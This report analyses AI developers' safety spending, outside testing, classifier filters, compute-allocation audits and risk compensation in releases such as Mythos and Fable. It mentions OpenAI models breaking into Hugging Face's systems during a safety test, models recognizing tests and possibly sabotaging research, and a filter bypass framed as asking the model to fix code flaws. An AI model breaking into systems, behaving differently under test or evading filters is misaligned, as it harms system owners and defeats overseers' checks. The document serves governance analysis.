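Competition has also reduced the time for testing. In July 2026, some outside evaluators said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a new model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often shared one connection to the model with a usage limit, so they reached the limit before finishing a thorough test. The article appeared a week after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

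Companies' answers to a Future of Life Institute survey a few months earlier are only slightly more reassuring. The institute asked for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had received. The two companies that answered this question chose "more than two weeks", although the options included more than three and more than five. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they capped testers' usage, but at higher limits than the public's.

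The timing of outside tests matters as well as their length. OpenAI said outside testers finished their work after its own staff had begun using the model widely. That order makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, but less so if a model could do harm inside the company, for example by sabotaging research, a possibility OpenAI raised in the survey. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators want outside tests to begin during training.

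Outside evaluators' limited capacity and money also hold back testing. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR did not evaluate it directly because it was short of capacity and had put a longer joint project first. Good tests are also becoming expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten would cost up to $1 million, which is a lot for a small evaluator but about 0.2% of the $500 million that a week's delay might cost Anthropic by the earlier estimate.

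A developer could easily pay for such tests, but evaluators may hesitate to criticize a developer that funds them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said evaluators already "have to stay on their good side", because companies grant access voluntarily. A law that guaranteed access, or a common fund that all developers paid into, would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test.

### What Anthropic's filters cost

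The compute a safeguard needs can fall sharply within a year, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous requests such as questions about making chemical or biological weapons. The first prototype was hard to fool, but it refused too many harmless questions and used too much compute to be practical.

In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* described an improved version of the safeguard. One classifier screened the user's question and another screened the answer as the model generated it. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the model's refusals, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. But in a public challenge the next month, one participant found a method that worked on every test question.

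*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a design that uses much less compute. A lightweight probe checks every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The first two rows of the table are Anthropic's results, and the others are derived from them.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
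| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra cost for each $1 billion spent on running the model | $237 million | About $10 million |
| Refusals per million requests | 3,800 | 500 |

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year running a model that could contribute to a $10 billion disaster. Counting only compute, the 2025 filter would cost about $240 million a year, so it was worth buying if it lowered the yearly chance of the disaster by about 2.4 percentage points. The 2026 filter would cost about $10 million a year, so it needs to lower the chance by only 0.1 points. A company that would bear just 2% of the loss has at most $200 million at stake, so it would never have bought the older filter, but it would buy the newer one if that lowered the chance by at least 5 points.

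Cost was therefore a fair reason to hesitate in early 2025, but it is a poor one now. Smaller developers do not have to build their own filters, since the Frontier Model Forum lists ready-made classifiers from Google and Meta. The remaining difficulty is scope, because Anthropic's figures are for filters that cover a few subjects, and a filter for all hacking questions would block many computer security professionals.

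### Safeguards that companies paid for

Companies do sometimes make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a consortium and experimented with training another model, Opus 4.7, to be worse at hacking, which also makes it less useful to security professionals. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after finding that it flattered users too much.

The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Opus 4.7 while saying publicly that it was hard to be confident whether the model could give serious help with known biological or chemical weapons. In New Orleans, by contrast, the Army Corps of Engineers waited for a better storm-surge model.

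OpenAI monitors the AI agents that write code for its staff. A reasoning model, running at its highest setting, reads each agent's full record and reports suspicious actions. This takes a lot of compute, but it protects OpenAI's own code and research, so the company gets much of the benefit.

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions is harder to explain by self-interest. The company lost the contract over its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its reputation for caution may appeal to customers and staff, but the company could not have known that this would make up for the loss. The institute's reviewers still criticized its other military work.

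### Which explanation fits which omission

Cost, competition, disagreement about the risk and doubt about a safeguard can all be sincere reasons for leaving it out. The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Skipped or delayed | Cost | Competition | Disagreement about the risk | Doubt that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause alone | Strong | Strong | Weak: Anthropic and OpenAI accept that the risk is grave | Partial: rivals may carry on |
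| More time for outside testers | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial: models increasingly recognize tests |
| Outside tests before internal use | Partial | Likely | Partial: many tests assume that customers are the danger | Weak |
| Trials with volunteers | Likely | Likely | Weak | Weak |
| Extra training in dangerous tasks | Weak | Weak | Strong for models with private weights | Weak |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Strong: the model becomes less useful | Partial | Weak | Strong: users can restore it |
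| Publishing a framework | Weak | Weak | Strong for Mistral, whose leaders play down extreme risks | Partial |
| Independent audit of the framework | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |

These explanations fit the lack of audits worst, because auditing past decisions does not delay a new release and the fee would be trivial for companies of this size. The Future of Life Institute found no provision for an internal or external audit in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI requires outside security audits for its more dangerous models. Anthropic has promised a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were safe.

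Illinois law already requires a yearly independent audit, but an audit may reveal little if it checks a company against a weak standard. Anthropic wrote a second, thinner framework to comply with California's law, and Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked the company against it would probably find nothing wrong. This is the best argument against audits, but it is a reason to write better standards rather than to give up on audits.

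Companies may be more worried about what an auditor would find than about the price of the audit. Once a problem is documented, the company has to fix it, disclose it or explain why not, and any of these could cost far more than the audit. The same worry would help explain why dam owners and the Corps put off cheap investigations for so long.

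## How much do AI developers spend on safety?

Anthropic appears to be the only leading AI developer that has published an estimate of how much of its compute goes to safety. It estimated that safety accounted for about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it then had to safety, but former staff say it delivered far less. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have apparently never given a figure.

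### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic released the estimate on September 17, 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for the public to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic included compute partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

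Anthropic tallied its compute use from July 13 to July 20 and found that safety work took about 6% of the compute used for research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure excludes the machines that serve customers, and so presumably the filters that run alongside them. It also excludes costs other than compute, such as salaries, outside testers' fees and the sales a company gives up when it delays a release.

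The percentage alone does not show how Anthropic classified borderline work such as monitoring. Anthropic runs a system that checks its AI agents' actions before they take effect. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the system covered more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A company could count the compute for these checks as safety work or as overhead for the agents' work.

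A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety work takes 6 units of compute every week and all other research usually takes 94, so the safety share is 6%. If a large training run raises the other research to 150 units, the safety share falls to 3.8%. In a quiet week with 54 units of other research, it rises to 10%. Anthropic calls its figures a snapshot and expects them to shift if developers agree to slow down.

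IT之家 also reports the company's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure total effort. For example, if 100 of a company's 500 researchers worked on safety, and each used a quarter as much compute as each of the others, safety would have 20% of the researchers but 5.9% of the compute.

This objection will weaken as AI does more of the research, because spending will shift from salaries to compute. By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

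### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team and set a four-year deadline. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date", spread over those four years.

That promise was for a fixed amount, which would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, and so owed the team 20. If it used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, it would use 4,000 units over the four years, and the team's 20 would be 0.5% of the total. Tripling roughly matches the yearly growth that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives for OpenAI's spending on compute.

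In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, reported that the team's allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. One source said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 5% a year, 20% every year, or very little until the fourth year.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, followed in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about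 16.

When US senators asked in the summer of 2024 whether OpenAI would keep this promise, the company replied that the 20% had always been for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving safety "at least 20% of the computing resources". If that meant 20% of all the company's compute, rather than 20% of what it had in July 2023, safety would get 800 units in the example above instead of 20.

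The company-wide reading also makes the promise easier to keep, because OpenAI can count work that other teams would have done anyway. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has given to safety under either reading, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Leike said publicly, under his own name, that the original team was short of compute, which is fairly strong evidence, but there is much less evidence about how much compute OpenAI as a whole gave to safety.

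### What the other developers have disclosed

| Developer | Closest public figure | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of research and development compute in one week of July 2026 | Other weeks, staff, money |
| OpenAI | 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, promised over four years | How much it delivered |
| Google DeepMind | Its main team for the safety of advanced AI grew by 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024 | The team's compute and budget |
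| Meta | About $5 billion on "safety and security" in 2023 | How much, if any, went to the safety of AI models |
| xAI | None | Everything |

Google DeepMind's figures come from an August 2024 post by three of its safety researchers. Together they imply that the team nearly doubled in under two years, but doubling a small team can cost little. Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's figure at a January 2024 Senate committee hearing on children's safety online. It mainly covers the policing of social networks, such as removing harmful posts and fake accounts, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's. Alphabet and Meta publish their total research spending every year but don't list AI safety separately.

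The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. None of the 37 indicators in its index measures how much a company spends on safety, though two cover safety research and support for outside researchers.

Outsiders could learn something about safety spending from job advertisements. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher could count the safety jobs in it. But advertisements show the jobs that a company wants to fill and don't show how much compute the new staff will get.

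OpenAI's spending is separate from that of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. In October 2025 the Foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares and committed $25 billion to two causes, curing diseases and "AI resilience", which includes protection against the dangers of AI. It set no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money. Its grants go to outsiders and may pay for valuable safety research, but they do not give OpenAI's own safety staff more processors or its testers more time before a release.

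### What 6% could mean in dollars

Anthropic has not disclosed how much it spends on research compute, so the share cannot be converted directly into a dollar amount. The closest figure is Epoch AI's estimate that the company spent nearly $10 billion on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The table applies the 6% to the whole quarter, under three assumptions about how much of that total was for research.

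| Research's part of the $10 billion | Research compute | Safety at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | $120 million |
| 50% | $5 billion | $300 million |
| 70% | $7 billion | $420 million |

The highest assumption is close to an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about $5 billion of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 went to research. Anthropic had far more paying customers to serve in 2026, so its research share may well be smaller. If the July week was also unusual, and the safety share for the quarter was between 4% and 8%, the possible sums range from $80 million to $560 million.

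Dividing by total compute instead of research compute would not solve the problem, because companies differ in which machines they pay for. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google also sell access to Anthropic's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the machines that serve those customers but may not be able to switch them to research. Until 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent machines at its cloud partners. Two companies with identical research programs could report different safety shares because their contracts differ.

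A growing company can multiply its safety spending many times over while safety's share of the total stays flat or falls. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Under the middle assumption, it now spends more than two-thirds of that amount on safety compute every three months. Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on what the money is for. A method for inspecting a model's reasoning may cost about the same to invent however large the company is, while the work of testing new models grows with the number of models and what they can do.

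### Work that serves both purposes

Much safety research also makes models more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviors they preferred. They were working on the safety problem of how to give a system goals that are hard to write down. The same method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, one of the industry's most successful products. A developer could count spending on that work as safety, capabilities research, or both.

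Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a rule for such cases. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models' abilities, so they need a definition with three properties:

1. Cutting the compute that falls under it really does slow progress.
2. It still works when companies relabel or rearrange their projects to escape it.
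3. Experts mostly agree on how to apply it.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and outsiders to keep their access to the models. They therefore exempt safety work and product development, both narrowly defined. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than exempt real capabilities research. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

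*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts work that improves a model's abilities at all as capabilities work, even if the work also improves safety.

These rules suit a limit on capabilities research, but they would understate what a company does for safety. Suppose that of every 100 units of research compute, 4 go to work that only improves safety, 10 to work that improves both safety and abilities, and 86 to everything else. The strict definition gives a safety share of 4%, while a broader one that counts all work with a safety benefit gives 14%. A company that wants to look careful will prefer the broader definition. Publishing both numbers would be more informative than arguing over which is right, because the difference between them shows how much work is in dispute.

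### How an outsider could check

Anthropic measured the 6% figure itself. It plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor figures like this one, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

A more formal proposal is the verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular report on how a company uses its compute, checked by an outside auditor. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents it as a first step toward slowing AI development, ideally with government support for the auditors. Better information about safety spending would be a by-product.

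Dean and Larsen describe how it would work:

1. The company logs every job on its machines. Each entry records the hours of processor time, the type of processor, the dates and who ran the job. Depending on the job, it also records the model, the code and data, and any further jobs that an AI agent started.
2. It converts the different processors to a common unit, and sorts the jobs into categories using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much equipment stood idle.
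3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An independent auditor checks the report.

In their example of a completed disclosure, an imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for filters that check for misuse, and 21% for serving customers, including 2% whose output goes back into training. The remaining 7% is idle. If all the "other research" is safety work, safety takes 5.9% of research compute, close to Anthropic's figure. The company could also truthfully say that it uses 4% of its total compute for safety, or 8% if it includes the filters.

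The random sample is a fairly powerful check that takes little effort. Jobs that use more compute are more likely to be drawn. If capabilities research made up 10% of the compute that the company had labeled as something else, a sample of 30 jobs would include at least one mislabeled job about 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would be about 45%. The check works only if the job descriptions are accurate enough for a reader to recognize the mistake.

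The log's completeness is the hardest thing to check. Lifland points out that an auditor has to confirm that the visible machines are doing what the company says and that there are no hidden ones. A company could also move research to somebody else's computers, or have its publicly available models do research disguised as customer use and then bring the results back inside. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. Managers under pressure could also misreport without lying, by finding reasons to classify doubtful projects favorably.

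Privacy and secrecy would limit what auditors could see. Some customers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping their conversations, so the log would have no transcripts of them. The log would also describe unreleased models and training data, which rivals and foreign governments would want to steal.

Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures, even against a company trying to deceive them. That is accurate enough to tell whether capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute or 20%, the kind of change Dean and Larsen want to verify. It is much less useful for checking a safety share of about 6%, because if the error is a percentage of all compute, it could be as large as the whole safety program.

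For now, the penalty for a false report may matter more than the precision of the audit. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California law requires, then move it to financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers themselves before signing.

### What a share says about underfunding

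A 6% share could be too little, too much, or the right amount badly distributed. To tell which, one would have to know what the next safety project would cost and how much it would lower the risk, and an average over all projects doesn't show either. The completion percentages for the New Orleans levees had a similar weakness.

Measuring compute also leaves out most of the safeguards that developers skip. Independent audits and longer access for outside testers use very little compute, and a pause in training uses none. A company could double the share of compute it uses for safety and still refuse to wait a week. A week's delay might cost Anthropic about $500 million, which is more than a full quarter's spending on safety compute under any of the three assumptions in the table.

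A high share can be a sign of waste. If the public or a regulator judged developers by this number, developers could most easily raise it by running safety experiments on more machines than necessary. Any rule that sets a minimum share has this problem.

The figures are more useful for following one company over time. If Anthropic repeated its estimate every month with the same definitions, it would at least need to explain a steady fall in the share, especially if its models were becoming more dangerous. Outsiders can also compare a share with a promise if the company specified the period and total that the promise covers. OpenAI did not specify how much of its promise was due each year, so it was difficult to tell when the company had fallen behind.

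The refusals that Fortune reported are better evidence of underfunding than either percentage. OpenAI had publicly accepted that the work was needed, set a deadline for it and promised the compute. Its leaders then turned down specific requests from the people it had put in charge of the work. That looks like deferral, though some of the requests may not have justified the compute. Researchers normally have to say how many processors they need and what they hope to find out, so outside evaluators with access to the requests could compare the refused ones with the capabilities research that received the compute instead.

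## Do AI safeguards encourage riskier releases?

Spending more on safety does not always make a developer's products safer, because the developer can use the added protection to release something more dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public, and nine weeks later it sold public access to a similarly capable model with added filters. The filters clearly made that release possible. It is much harder to establish whether the public faced more risk as a result, and almost no research has tested how developers respond to better safeguards.

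### What the claim is

A safeguard could lead a developer to take more risk in four ways. The developer may:

1. release a more capable model than it would otherwise have dared to;
2. release a model sooner;
3. give the model to more people, or give it more access to their files and accounts;
4. drop another precaution, such as outside testing, because the safeguard seems to make it unnecessary.

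All four are forms of risk compensation, but safety frameworks are designed to allow the first three. A company that has built the safeguards its framework requires may release the model. Similarly, a railway that fits better brakes and then runs faster trains is not reckless if the brakes work.

This reasoning fails if the safeguards are weaker than the developer believes. If a company thinks its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests but it stops only 90%, ten times as many get through as the company expects, and it will expect a tenth of the harm it actually causes. The reasoning also fails if exposure, here the number and seriousness of misuse attempts, grows faster than the safeguard reduces the harm.

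### From Mythos to Fable

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos widely |
| April 7 | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to selected partners only |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
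| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organizations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide, a day after the government lifts its controls |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and keeps Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work. The company's safety framework did not require this restriction, and the company still rated the catastrophic risks as low. The programmer Willison quoted Anthropic's plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and its hope of eventually offering Mythos-class models at scale.

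Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable, classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival's model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model answers instead, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one in a brief test.

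The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the filters. They had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The company also said that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

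Anthropic had objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process, but argued that a general standard of recalling models over such narrow flaws would halt nearly all releases by every leading developer.

### Careful staging, or permission?

Much of what Anthropic did before the launch looks like careful staging. In April, it stated its condition for a public release without knowing whether it could meet it. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also accepted drawbacks that a company looking for an excuse to release would probably have avoided. The filters annoyed users by blocking harmless requests, and business customers had to let Anthropic keep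 their data for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic therefore added a precaution, but for most of the model's abilities it gave up its most effective one, which was keeping the model away from the public.

The speed and scale of the release fit the other reading better. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic set the condition and decided when it had met it. It wanted to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", charged less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and within three days described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

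In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". If that is right, the public received a more capable model at about the old level of risk. Economists would call this complete risk compensation, because the whole benefit of the safeguards went toward greater capability instead of lower risk.

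Releasing a riskier model with safeguards can still be worthwhile. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable took a day to make a change throughout Stripe's software that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. But however well the filters work, the release is only worthwhile if the old level of risk was acceptable.

Anthropic has kept the same arrangement since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company adjusted its safety measures again with Fable 5.1 in September.

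### When better safety technology lowers risk, and when it doesn't

Robert Trager and four co-authors modeled companies competing over a risky technology. In their model, a company that releases a more capable system is more likely to beat its rivals but also more likely to cause a disaster. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, in which Modeling Cooperation introduces an interactive version of the model, explains that a safety breakthrough makes any given system safer but also gives companies a reason to choose a riskier one.

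An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects can combine, even without a competitor. A developer can release a modest model that would earn $10 billion or a strong one that would earn $12 billion. The developer earns nothing if a disaster occurs, and it chooses the model with the higher expected profit.

| Safety technology | Chance of disaster (modest, strong) | Expected profit in $ billion (modest, strong) | Model released | Resulting chance of disaster |
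|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4%, 24% | 9.60, 9.12 | Modest | 4% |
| Halves both risks | 2%, 12% | 9.80, 10.56 | Strong | 12% |
| Removes 90% of both | 0.4%, 2.4% | 9.96, 11.71 | Strong | 2.4% |

The moderate improvement triples the risk because it makes the strong model worth releasing. The large improvement lowers the risk because the developer has nothing more dangerous to switch to. Both improvements lower the risk from a careless developer that would have released the strong model from the start, first from 24% to 12% and then to 2.4%.

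In Trager's model, too, better safety technology always lowers the risk from companies that already release the most capable systems they can build. It may lower the risk from moderately careful companies only a little, because they have room to take more risk. Anthropic was holding back a model in April 2026, so it belonged to the careful group, which is more likely to respond to better safeguards with riskier releases.

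Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would raise the total risk, because the improvement would have to apply at every level of performance and the competition would have to take a particular mathematical form. The risk rises easily in the example above only because its two models are so far apart. A more realistic worry is that competition cancels some or all of the benefit.

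*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models races between states, and its results are less reassuring. In the model, safety improvements can raise the total risk until the technology is fairly safe, after which further improvements reduce it. That turning point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile, because hostile rivals need little encouragement to use the riskiest version.

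*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more firms join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed rather than safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe if there are few enough firms that winning is worth more than it risks, but raises it if there are more. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says firms would race even for a prize with a negative expected value because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

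Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did not model improvements in safety technology. But making a safeguard cheaper frees money and compute much as a larger budget does, so it might also help in a small industry and do harm in a crowded one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly concluded that cheaper compute makes AI safer or more dangerous depending on whether it improves safety or performance faster.

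Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Faster progress in safety research makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain, but never entirely rules out racing. When the hazard is low, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown and can settle into racing at full speed. By the same logic, a safeguard that lowered the hazard itself could make racing more likely.

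Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, suggests that a race can limit the value of safety work. In the model's starting scenario, three racing companies give 5% of their compute to safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to give 25% lowers that chance to about 54%, while holding all three to the same limit on capabilities research lowers it to about 4%. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan applies the result to an accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development.

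### Exposure and layers that fail together

As with levees, a safeguard that removes a share s of the risk leaves people worse off if exposure grows by a factor of more than 1 ÷ (1 − s). Whether an AI release crosses that threshold depends heavily on what one compares it with. Suppose a model's vetted partners would make one serious attempt to misuse it each year, the public would make 1,000, and each success would do $10 million of damage.

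| Release | Successful misuses a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners, no filters | 1 | $10 million |
| Public, no filters | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| Public, filters that stop 99% | 10 | $100 million |

The filters prevent 99% of the harm that an unfiltered public release would do. But the filtered release still does ten times as much harm as the restricted one, because exposure has grown 1,000-fold and the filters can offset only 100-fold growth. The filters would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to bring the loss back to $10 million. The extra $90 million a year in losses may be worth accepting if the public gains more than that from using the model.

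Fable's protection combines training to refuse, classifiers, and later analysis of how people used the model. If three such layers missed 20%, 5% and 10% of dangerous requests and failed independently, 0.1% of them would get past all three. Exposure would then have to grow 1,000-fold to cancel out the protection.

Now suppose that 1% of attackers disguise their requests in a way that defeats every layer. About 1.1% of requests then get through, so exposure can grow only 91-fold before it cancels the safeguards' benefit. If the trick spreads to half of all attackers, about half of the requests get through, and doubling exposure cancels the benefit. An engineer who tested each layer separately would miss this weakness, because each layer would have performed as specified.

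Requests that look like ordinary defensive work might plausibly get past all the layers together, since every layer has to recognize that something is wrong. Anthropic understood the technique in the Amazon report as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Keeping data for 30 days helps somewhat, because staff can search old conversations once somebody reports a new technique. Anthropic does not appear to have published an estimate of how often its layers fail together.

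Companies can also share weaknesses. Using a theoretical model, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (*AI Safety and Competition*, 2026) find that firms are more likely to rush a product to market when their technologies are closely related.

### Do people relax when a machine is watching?

Experiments show that people often pay less attention when they expect a machine to warn them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to point out a problem that both groups could see on their gauges, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

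A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a closer parallel to an AI developer's decision. Uber was testing a self-driving car with a human operator on board to take over in an emergency. It had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone and that Uber had done too little to prevent this kind of complacency. Uber disabled the emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other, so overconfidence was not the only cause. Still, the company had removed two protections and relied heavily on one person's attention.

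Only one behavioral experiment appears to have studied AI races directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated competition. Their choices depended mainly on who was ahead, and less on the level of risk or their own attitude to it. This is some evidence against risk compensation, because a safeguard can encourage riskier choices only in people who respond to the level of risk. Someone who cuts corners because a rival is winning would presumably do so with or without a safeguard. But the participants were not running AI companies, and a simple game leaves out the lawyers, safety staff and regulators who might object.

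### What release data could show

There is very little evidence on how developers themselves behave. The Mythos and Fable releases are a single case with no comparison, since nobody outside Anthropic knows when it would have released such a model if the filters had failed their tests. Bengio and colleagues note that there is limited evidence on how well common safeguards work over the long term, so it is also hard to tell whether developers overestimate theirs.

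To test the claim, researchers would need several facts about each release:

- when the model was ready, and when each group of users got it;
- its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and which tools and accounts it could reach;
- how well the safeguards worked before release and some months later;
- which other precautions the company added or dropped.

Researchers could compare companies that adopted a new filter with companies that did not, to see whether the first group began releasing models faster or more widely. The results could be misleading, since a company may build a filter because it has already decided to release the model, just as governments often build levees where they already expect a town to grow. One solution would be for companies to record, before testing a safeguard, what they will do if it fails. The weakened promises to pause cannot replace these records, because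 the companies that explained the changes cited their rivals rather than better filters.

Researchers could also study how companies respond when someone defeats a safeguard after release. A company that treats the safeguard as a condition of release should restrict the model until it has fixed any serious flaw. Anthropic withdrew Fable in June because the government's order left it little choice, but it considered the flaw too minor to justify a recall. Careful and careless companies might both have taken that view, so a useful study would need a range of cases, including some with serious flaws.

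### Would releases stop without safeguards?

Even if safeguards do encourage releases, withholding safeguards might not prevent many releases. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, had announced a tool with hacking abilities equivalent to Mythos's. In the same period, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, which it first limited to trusted partners at the government's request. If one developer had held back a model for lack of filters, customers and criminals could soon have used other models.

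Missing safeguards can still delay a release, as Anthropic's restraint in April showed. Whether the delay is worth having depends on its length. Suppose an unprotected model does $100 million of harm a month and filters would prevent 90% of it. With filters, a model released in January does $120 million of harm by the end of the year. Without them, the developer waits two months before releasing the model, and it does $1 billion of harm in the remaining ten months. Withholding the filters would reduce the harm that year only if it delayed the release by nearly eleven months.

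Risk compensation narrows this gap but would have to be very strong to close it. If the filters led the developer to release a model five times as dangerous, the year's harm would be $600 million, still well below $1 billion. The public would be worse off with the filters only if the model were more than eight times as dangerous.

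## How should an AI developer's safety budget be set?

A developer can set its safety budget by one of four rules:

1. Give safety a fixed share of the company's money or compute.
2. Keep adding safeguards until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.
3. Spend whatever it takes to keep the risk below a stated limit.
4. Train or release a model only after named safeguards work.

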